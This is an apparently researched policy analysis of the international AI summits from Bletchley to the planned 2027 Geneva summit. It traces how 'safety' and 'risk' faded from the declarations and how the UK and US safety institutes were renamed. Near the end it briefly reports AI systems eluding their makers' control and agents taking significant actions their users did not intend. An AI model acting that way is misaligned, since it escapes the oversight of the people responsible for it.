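The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), EU governments discussed drafts of it on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and received a final version on 4 February. Trump took office on 20 January, during this process. The US election therefore cannot explain the title or the themes, but it could have affected the wording.

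The Prime Minister of Canada has published the full statement. Its signatories affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- better coordination of international governance

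In the second priority of the summit's statement, "safe" is one of seven adjectives describing AI. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means misinformation. The statement contains nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The signatories also praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. In diplomatic texts, "note" is about the weakest verb, because it implies neither approval nor further action. An early draft seen by MLex would have committed the governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the commitments. The final text also drops mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

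It is not clear who asked for these cuts. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. If the report is correct, the drafters met only the first demand, since the final statement discusses the environment and refers to the UN several times. Meeting that demand required little change from the French organisers, who had not planned to discuss existential risk.

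The wording on risks was fixed before the leaders met. It is the same in the final statement as in the version dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In the main later change, the drafters replaced a claim to have worked on a map of existing AI governance with a vaguer sentence about taking note of discussions elsewhere.

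The signatories end by looking forward to four "milestones": a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics hosted by Thailand and UNESCO, the 2025 World AI Conference, and the UN's AI for Good summit. The list omits the next summit in their own series, so a government that wanted to revive the threshold plan had no agreed date, place or instruction to cite.

### Why the US and the UK did not sign

Canada's copy of the summit statement lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. They include 22 of the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, among them China. The six missing from the list are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

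In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK agreed with much of the text but thought it did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The UK did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The refusal invited suspicion that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, but the prime minister's office told reporters "This isn't about the US", as BusinessCloud reported. The official reason is consistent with what Britain had wanted since 2023. But the letter does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, and "national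 security" could cover many other things, so there is too little evidence to call the refusal a defence of the Bletchley agenda.

The US government declined to give its reasons for not signing the summit's statement, according to the Law Gazette. The best evidence of them is the speech by Vice President JD Vance, who told the other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". CSIS cites reports that the US delegation disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

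Britain wanted more on security in the text, and the United States apparently wanted almost all the other subjects cut back. France had left out catastrophic risk, but the United States still did not sign, because its reported objections were to the subjects France had included instead.

### The organisers' case

The organisers had a good argument for the change, and most of it did not depend on denying extreme risks. They began with who takes part. According to the French government's press kit, only seven countries belonged to all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 belonged to none. Bouverot said on the podcast that people from poorer countries kept asking her for computing power, data and practical training. Most of these countries do not build frontier models and cannot test them, so a small meeting about thresholds would offer them little. She also asked what technical testing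 and frontier models meant to ordinary citizens, compared with better cancer detection.

The organisers also wanted to deal with effects that people could already see. Their press kit includes a forecast that the AI industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, along with calls for low-carbon power and common ways of measuring environmental damage. Bouverot thought AI was changing about 80% of jobs, and that employers could not manage such a change "against the unions". France included unions and employers in the preparations, whereas Britain had not invited unions to Bletchley.

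Public-interest AI was the most ambitious part of the summit. The organisers feared that a few private companies would control the technology and that smaller countries would lose any influence over it. They responded by funding shared data, open tools and training. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports that the resulting body, Current AI, started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropists and companies such as Google and Salesforce.

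France also stood to gain from this agenda. Macron used the slogan "plug, baby, plug" on stage to advertise French nuclear electricity to companies that build data centres, and the government announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. These benefits help explain why France preferred these arguments, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

The summit delivered some of what the organisers promised, including money for Current AI and an agreement among the signatories to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The number of signatory states rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58, although this makes the text look more global than it was. Of the 36 states that had not signed individually at Bletchley, 21 were members of the EU, which had signed as a bloc. The number of African signatories rose from three to seven.

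The signatories in Paris wrote that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", but ministers had already discussed AI's energy use in Seoul. At most, Paris was the first summit where companies and civil society were present for that discussion.

The Paris summit's record is weakest on present harms. Its statement has one sentence about misinformation and does not mention bias, discrimination or privacy. The Bletchley Declaration mentions bias and privacy, although campaigners had attacked the Bletchley summit for ignoring such harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main concern is extreme risk, also found the discussion of current harms in Paris "notably muted".

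### The critics' case

The critics argued that France had left a gap by turning the only summit on extreme risks into one more meeting about jobs and access, which would add little. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the UN, the OECD, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI already discussed the wider effects of AI, and that Bletchley had complemented them by focusing on extreme risks. The UK had made a similar argument in 2023.

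The organisers could reply that those other forums left out 119 countries. That is a fair point about the OECD and the G20 but a weaker one about the UN, whose members had agreed in September 2024 to start a global dialogue on AI.

Other critics were harsher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the organisers of entirely ignoring the promises made in Seoul. These critics did not dispute that the summit had moved from extreme risk to innovation and the public good, but a commentary published by eTrade for all counted that move as a success.

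Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", which is accurate for the statement but overstated for the week. The trust group's remit included misuse, experts met to discuss thresholds, and CSIS describes side events about loss of control. The new scientific report commissioned at Bletchley was also discussed, though in a back room. These events kept specialists talking but did not oblige any government to act.

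The critics' main claim therefore holds for the parts of the summit that commit governments. Catastrophic risk no longer appeared in the title or the agreed text, and nothing replaced the governments' threshold plan. A later host could still have brought the subject back, if there was another summit. CSIS expected India to host the next one, but some European officials told its researchers they were considering asking for the series to end.

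## The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, 2026, and the plans for Geneva, 2027

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, on a larger scale than any earlier host had attempted. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at about 600,000. Bletchley had about 150 guests. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government had deliberately made the summit open so that more people could hear leading thinkers on AI.

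### India's title, aims and themes

The Indian government explained in a background note from IndiaAI, its national AI programme, that the word "impact" stood for a shift from "high-level political statements" to measurable results. The summit had the motto "A time for impact" and three guiding aims, or "sutras". "People" meant AI that respects different cultures and leaves nobody behind. "Planet" meant AI that uses fewer resources and helps to protect the environment. "Progress" meant sharing the benefits fairly and giving more countries access to data, computing power and advanced models.

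Seven working groups, the "chakras", turned these aims into subjects for discussion. Each has a matching paragraph in the summit's declaration.

| Theme in the background note | Purpose | Heading in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | teach AI skills and help workers change jobs | Human Capital |
| Inclusion | make AI work in more languages and cultures | Access for Social Empowerment |
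| Safe and Trusted AI | give every country tools to test and audit AI | Secure and Trusted AI |
| Resilience | cut the energy that AI needs | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency |
| Science | widen access to AI research tools and partnerships | Science |
| Democratizing AI Resources | spread data, computing power and models | Democratizing AI Resources |
| Social Good | help countries copy successful public uses of AI | Economic Growth and Social Good |

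Before negotiations on the declaration began, India had described the summit's seven themes without mentioning catastrophic risks such as weapons or loss of control. These risks would have fit best under "Safe and Trusted AI", but IndiaAI focused that theme on tools for detecting bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms, and warned that regulation might stifle innovation. It did include safety tests before a model's release, which could in principle cover engineered pathogens.

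### India's case for access and development

India's argument starts with unequal access to AI. A few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data and models, and IndiaAI argued that their systems mainly reflect the languages and cultures of the places that built them. Billions of people speak languages that these systems handle badly. For a government in India's position, the most pressing problem is that AI doesn't yet work for the country's citizens.

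In a September 2025 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, Krishnan called AI probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". On this view, delay would also do great harm, and a summit that discusses only the dangers of AI leaves that harm out.

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, gave the most direct defence. In a June podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said existential risk was a fine topic for countries that do not depend on AI for the most basic services. He argued that AI could improve health care and schooling in the Global South, so opening the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" would be the wrong framing.

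He seems to have picked the number for effect. It is one hundredth of the lowest forecasting-tournament estimate that Saeri and colleagues cite, and it makes the case for a summit on catastrophic risk look much weaker than their figures do. The rest of his argument does not depend on the number. A country that needs AI to reach patients who have no doctor can reasonably weigh the same risk differently from a country that already has enough doctors.

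Ravindran also disputed that India had neglected safety. According to the podcast's episode notes, more than 60% of the summit's events were about safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. In the interview, however, Ravindran's list of the topics counted in the 60% begins with "access", India's main theme. The summit could therefore have reached that figure while spending little time on safety in the Bletchley sense.

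A better point in his favour emerged after the summit. By June, companies were restricting access to models that could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and Singh and Ravindran discussed what this meant for India. A country without access to such a model cannot use it to fix flaws in its own software before attackers exploit them. Access and severe risk are therefore parts of the same problem. A summit could have treated them together, but India's declaration, which governments had endorsed four months earlier, did not connect them.

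The declaration also contains little on the harms that India itself had identified. In its note, IndiaAI called for urgent attention to job disruption, bias and rising energy use. The final text has a paragraph on skills in place of job disruption and one on efficiency in place of energy use, and it omits bias. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) quotes the Indian lawyer Mishi Choudhary as "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations". This weakens the host's case, because a summit that sets aside remote dangers in favour of present ones should be specific about the present ones.

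Others liked the change of tone. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that the summit had made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare, and that no Western summit would have used the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". African participation also grew. The published list of signatories includes twelve African states, up from seven in Paris, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

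### From "safe" to "secure"

Most of the new headings in the declaration only expand a short name, but two replace a word. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", the inclusion theme's full name according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to push global frameworks*, became "Access for Social Empowerment".

Both replacements removed a word that the US delegation had reportedly disliked in Paris. India may well have changed the headings to win an American signature, though no published document shows who asked for the changes. Both new headings appear in the Council of the EU draft of 10 February, so the change came before the summit opened. The working group seems to have kept its name, since Singh, the interviewer, still called it "Safe and Trusted AI" in the June podcast. India therefore apparently kept "safe" in its own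 programme but lost it, or gave it up, in the text that other governments had to accept. If so, the host had less control over the declaration than over the programme.

"Security" usually means protection against an attacker, so it suits the misuse of AI for weapons or hacking. "Safety" also covers accidents, including a model that acts against its developers' intentions with no attacker involved. The change from "safety" to "security" therefore makes loss of control harder to include than misuse.

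In the short paragraph under the new heading, the governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI a foundation for public trust and economic benefits. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They do not say whether "security in AI systems" means protecting the systems from attack or preventing them from harming people.

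One clause from New Delhi closely resembles a line in the 2023 Bletchley text published by the UK Government. At Bletchley, the countries affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which replaces "risks" with "aspects" and drops the urgency. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) interpreted the new clause as a cautious reference to dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens. A reader who knows the earlier texts might agree, but the governments named none of those dangers.

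The paragraph ends with two products of Ravindran's working group, the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note. The Commons is a shared online collection of tests, tools and good practices for countries with few resources. The note lists the issues that a national AI policy should address. According to Ravindran, 22 countries endorsed the note, and almost none would have done so if it had been prescriptive. The Commons did not have enough money to develop its own tools, so for the time being it would collect other people's. Both products are useful to a ministry that has never tested an AI system, but neither gives a government a way to act on a model it judges too dangerous.

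Speakers and attendees in New Delhi discussed catastrophic risk outside the official texts. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest edition of the scientific report that began at Bletchley. Perrigo reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security risks "with greater urgency than ever". Company heads were thus more willing to describe extreme outcomes in public than governments were in their joint text.

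### What the companies agreed to measure

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The 13 companies that signed include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Ravindran said two companies declined to sign but did not name them.

The companies made two voluntary promises. The first was to study how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form, so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, these results are due by the next AI summit. The second was to strengthen tests of how well their models work in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

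Neither promise requires a company to measure dangerous capabilities, set a severe-risk threshold or hold back a model. Perrigo noted that the commitments do not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks. The Seoul commitments still stood, at least on paper, and India added a task on another subject. But governments and journalists can give company promises only limited attention, and in New Delhi they gave it to the new ones.

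Ravindran regards the measurements as a form of safety work. He argued that nobody can manage job losses without knowing which jobs AI has taken over, and he considers it a safety problem when AI replaces people before it is ready to act independently. Tests in more languages might also reveal that a model's safeguards fail in some of them. These are fair arguments for the promises, though they use the word "safety" to cover much more than mass deaths or loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for binding rules on AI, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and hoped that binding agreements would follow.

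### The United States rejects global governance, then signs

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, led the US delegation. In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI policy must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that an international focus on "speculative risks" would protect the companies that already dominate the market and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. The French commission behind the Paris summit had also complained about barriers to entry, but it wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies, whereas Kratsios wanted other countries to buy from them. He announced loans and technical help for those that did.

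He welcomed the progression in the summits' names from safety to action to impact, but said it was "not clear" that the new names were much more than "cosmetic". He said too many forums still maintained an atmosphere of fear, and gave the UN's new dialogue on AI governance as an example. His comments suggest that renaming a forum is not enough to satisfy a government that objects to risk as a subject.

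The declaration came out the next day with the United States among its signatories. India had delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. The wording supports this, since "voluntary" appears ten times in about 800 words and the governments promise to respect national sovereignty. The text does not mention the United Nations, human rights, gender or climate, all of which featured in the Paris statement or its background. It avoids almost every point to which the US delegation had reportedly objected in Paris.

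Britain's signature is harder to explain. It had refused to sign in Paris partly because the statement had too little on national security. The New Delhi text mentions "security" but gives no detail about national security. Either Britain had since lowered its standard, or its stated objection was never the whole reason. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing the different national approaches to AI. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

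### The four leaders' texts compared

A word count gives a rough measure of how the subject changed. The table covers the texts that leaders or their representatives endorsed at each summit. The versions used are from the UK Government, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade, along with the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The count excludes titles and lists of signatories, and includes forms such as "risks" and "risk-based".

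| Text | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 4 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (IFAD) | 0 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues give different figures for references to "AI safety": 15, 14, 6 and 0. They appear to have counted the adjective "safe" as well, since adding it to the count above gives nearly the same figures (15, 12, 6 and 0).

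The number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Some later accounts, including one of the Carnegie India essays, give 92 countries, but they probably count the organisations as countries.

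The Bletchley Declaration is nearly twice as long as the Seoul Declaration, which explains part of the fall. But length cannot explain the zeros, because the New Delhi text is longer than the Seoul one.

More seriously, the table leaves out the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the most detailed text that governments have written about severe risk. The statement, which the Australian government reproduces, contains the word "risk" 22 times, more than the Bletchley Declaration. When ministers' texts are included, use of the word rose in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, rather than declining steadily from the time "safety" left the title.

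Counting the word "risk" also doesn't distinguish one risk from another. Two of the four instances in the Seoul Declaration are in the phrase "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation, and the single instance in the Paris text concerns misinformation. "Security" appears twice in the New Delhi text, both times about AI, whereas the Bletchley Declaration mentions only food security and cybersecurity. The governments kept some words for danger but stopped saying what the danger was, and a reader has to read the paragraphs to see this.

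Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories tripled and the word "risk" disappeared. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, attributes the wide support for the New Delhi text to its lack of firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. This is plausible for the United States, which signed it after refusing the previous text. The evidence is weaker for most of the other new signatories. Britain invited only 27 foreign governments to Bletchley, and every country there endorsed the declaration, so the figure of 28 reflects the guest list. The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration were also a selected group. Nobody asked the states in New Delhi to sign a warning about catastrophic harm, so the number that would have signed one is unknown.

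The New Delhi declaration also gives the series no mandate. The governments "look forward to continued cooperation", but they mention neither the earlier summits nor the next one, and leave the next host free to choose the subject.

### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. Its title, the Geneva AI Summit, is the most neutral since Seoul. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities for governments, which are to seize the opportunities of AI for prosperity and progress and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

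The word "safe" is therefore back, in second place and attached to the use of AI. A terrorist's attempt to make a weapon with an AI model would clearly fall under that heading. Loss of control fits less well, because it can begin while a company is still developing a model. The Swiss government says it has kept the framework open enough for new developments, so it would not prevent a session on either subject. The Seoul summit also had a neutral title, and it produced the plan for severe-risk thresholds.

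On 12 August 2026, the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the Geneva summit, according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Gianotti ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help to set the summit's scientific and political direction, recruit important participants and propose possible results. Someone who has led a large international laboratory may be more interested in shared technical work than a host whose main aim is investment, but she has not yet published an agenda that would show her priorities. The government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the event, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports.

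Swiss officials have given mixed signals about severe risks. In New Delhi, Ambassador Thomas Schneider said Switzerland had not yet decided on a focus and would build on the results of all four earlier summits (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Taken literally, those results include the threshold plan. He also compared AI to engines, which societies govern through thousands of separate rules for cars, aircraft and machines. The comparison suits AI in hospitals or banks, where the danger depends on the use, but is less apt for a general-purpose model if the same model could help with both a bank loan and a biological weapon.

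In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said he wanted governments to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries concerned with freedom online, so his list may not match Switzerland's own plans for the 2027 summit in Geneva. For that summit he emphasised participation by all countries, including developing ones, and better links between rules, science and practical uses. Ravindran hopes for much the same, and for more money to carry out what the governments agree.

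No detailed programme for Geneva seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the official description from August does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control or weapons. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can still influence the agenda through "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced one official event for 10 November, on how countries like Switzerland can cope with their dependence on American and Chinese AI. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes an earlier round of consultations, whose organisers sent their findings to the Swiss government in the spring. A government that wants a session on severe risks can use these channels, but it will have to make the case from the beginning. The only dated task carried over from New Delhi to Geneva is the companies' report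 on how people use AI.

The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028. Swiss President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which address catastrophic risk, as well as the Paris and New Delhi texts, which omit it. The two hosts have time to plan together, but so did South Korea and France after Bletchley, when Sunak named them as the next hosts.

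## The safety institutes and the scientific report that grew out of the summits

The summits also led governments to create bodies with their own staff. The UK launched an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the Biden administration set up an American counterpart. In November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, nine countries and the EU linked their institutes in an international network. Yoshua Bengio has led two editions of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

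During 2025 both institutes and the network dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the report kept it. If a body's name determines what it works on, the three renamed bodies should have moved away from catastrophic risk while the report continued to cover it.

### The UK institute keeps loss of control under "security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and announced no cut in the institute's budget.

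Bias was the main subject the institute dropped. According to eWeek, its stated goal in 2023 had been to "explore all the risks", including social harms. It would now "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, the institute had done little work on bias even when it was free to study it.

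The plans for loss of control were less clear, because every example in the press release involves a person misusing AI. Ten days later, Kyle wrote in his letter that risks might also come from "the models themselves" and that Britain could not afford to ignore them, which meant that "security" covered more than attackers. He told Parliament the same day that the institute would be "critical to this mission", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). The institute has kept working on the subject, and in December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

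Some critics objected less to the name than to the institute's new partners. AI Now saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Kyle described the partnership's purpose more narrowly, as assessing AI's "dual-use" scientific abilities, meaning those that could serve both research and weapons. Ministers at Seoul had described a similar risk, biological misuse.

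### The US centre changes its name twice

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in his department. Lutnick gave political reasons for the change, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He also indicated that the centre would not abandon safety.

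The centre's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. The list omits loss of control. "Such as" leaves room for it, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify work on a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated. Lutnick also tasked the centre with defending American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

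CAISI's name changed again in the autumn of 2026. President Trump said that the word "artificial" was inaccurate and that the government would call the technology superintelligence, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government adopted the term. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

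This second change comes closest to a controlled test of a name's effect, because the centre's mandate stayed almost the same when its name changed. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The current description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats that sentence with "SI" in place of "AI" and gives the same three examples of demonstrable risks.

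The centre took up loss of control anyway. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency and others in publishing guidance on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, according to NSA (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes alarming reports, shortly before then, of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Such incidents probably explain the guidance better than the centre's new name does, because they made the risk count as demonstrable.

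Work on misuse continued under all three names. In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Evaluators often use it to judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The ministers at Seoul had left open how to measure such help, so an agreed method would fill part of that gap.

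The centre also tests models before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do.

The public learns little about the results. ABC News reports that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. The guidance on control incidents had come out less than three weeks earlier, so the story's further claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. But NIST's list of publications suggests a change in what the centre makes public. Under its original name, the centre announced a joint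 pre-release test with the British institute. In the model assessments listed since then, NIST's summaries identify only two developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese.

The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this will let politicians soften its findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

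### The network turns from safety to measurement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December and said it reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The UK became the network's coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

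The members have since published work on how to test, but little on which dangers to test for. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control, they agree that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They also want tests in several languages, because a model's safeguards may work differently in each.

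Some evaluators use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm. The members did not agree on whether evaluators should do this, because some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not try to measure risk at all. The open question matters for catastrophic risk because, without a risk model, a government cannot tell from a high score on a biology test whether an AI system would be a better research assistant or a more dangerous weapon.

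In July 2026 the members published more detailed advice in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The members chose this subject because new outside evaluators are likely to start with such tests. A laboratory could use the advice equally well to test for weapons knowledge or translation ability.

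The neutral title lets governments with different aims work together. The American centre says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Kanishka Narayan, the British minister responsible for AI, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". Neither aim requires members to study catastrophic risk. Of the three renamed bodies, the network moved furthest from catastrophic risk in its published work.

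### Whether the old name was a liability

Defenders of the renamings can argue that dropping the word "safety" protected the work. After January 2025 the American institute answered to the Trump administration, which made clear in Paris that it disliked the safety agenda. On this view, a body with "safety" in its title was an obvious target for cuts, whatever work it did, and losing the word was worth it to keep the testers. The new title, which referred to standards and innovation, let Lutnick present the same tests for biological and chemical weapons as a service to industry.

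The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a fairly similar view, attributing "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" to bipartisan support, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Consistent with this, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put the centre into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its Republican sponsor thought the sum too low and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

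*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argues, however, that the new name came with new priorities, and calls the change a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The centre's duty to resist foreign regulation supports this reading, and so does the lack of public results on how American models perform. If a centre tests dangerous models without publishing the results, it may still help the government, but it does much less to help outsiders hold companies to their promises.

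Tests for weapons continued, as the defenders would expect, but public accountability declined, as Carvao feared. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the old name, and the committee that supported the renamed centre might have supported the original one too.

The British and US institutes both lost the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other, yet the British one has about eight times the money and has kept publishing about the oversight of frontier models. The loss of the word cannot explain that difference, which more likely reflects how much each government wanted the work done. The new name may have helped the US centre survive, but it did not secure a permanent director or regular publication.

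### The International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Bengio chairs the project and has final responsibility. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria were the lead writers on a team of more than 30, with guidance from more than 100 experts.

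Governments take part mainly through an advisory panel, whose members were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list includes India, China and the UK but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers, who had "full discretion" over the content, decide which comments to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments can support it without endorsing a policy.

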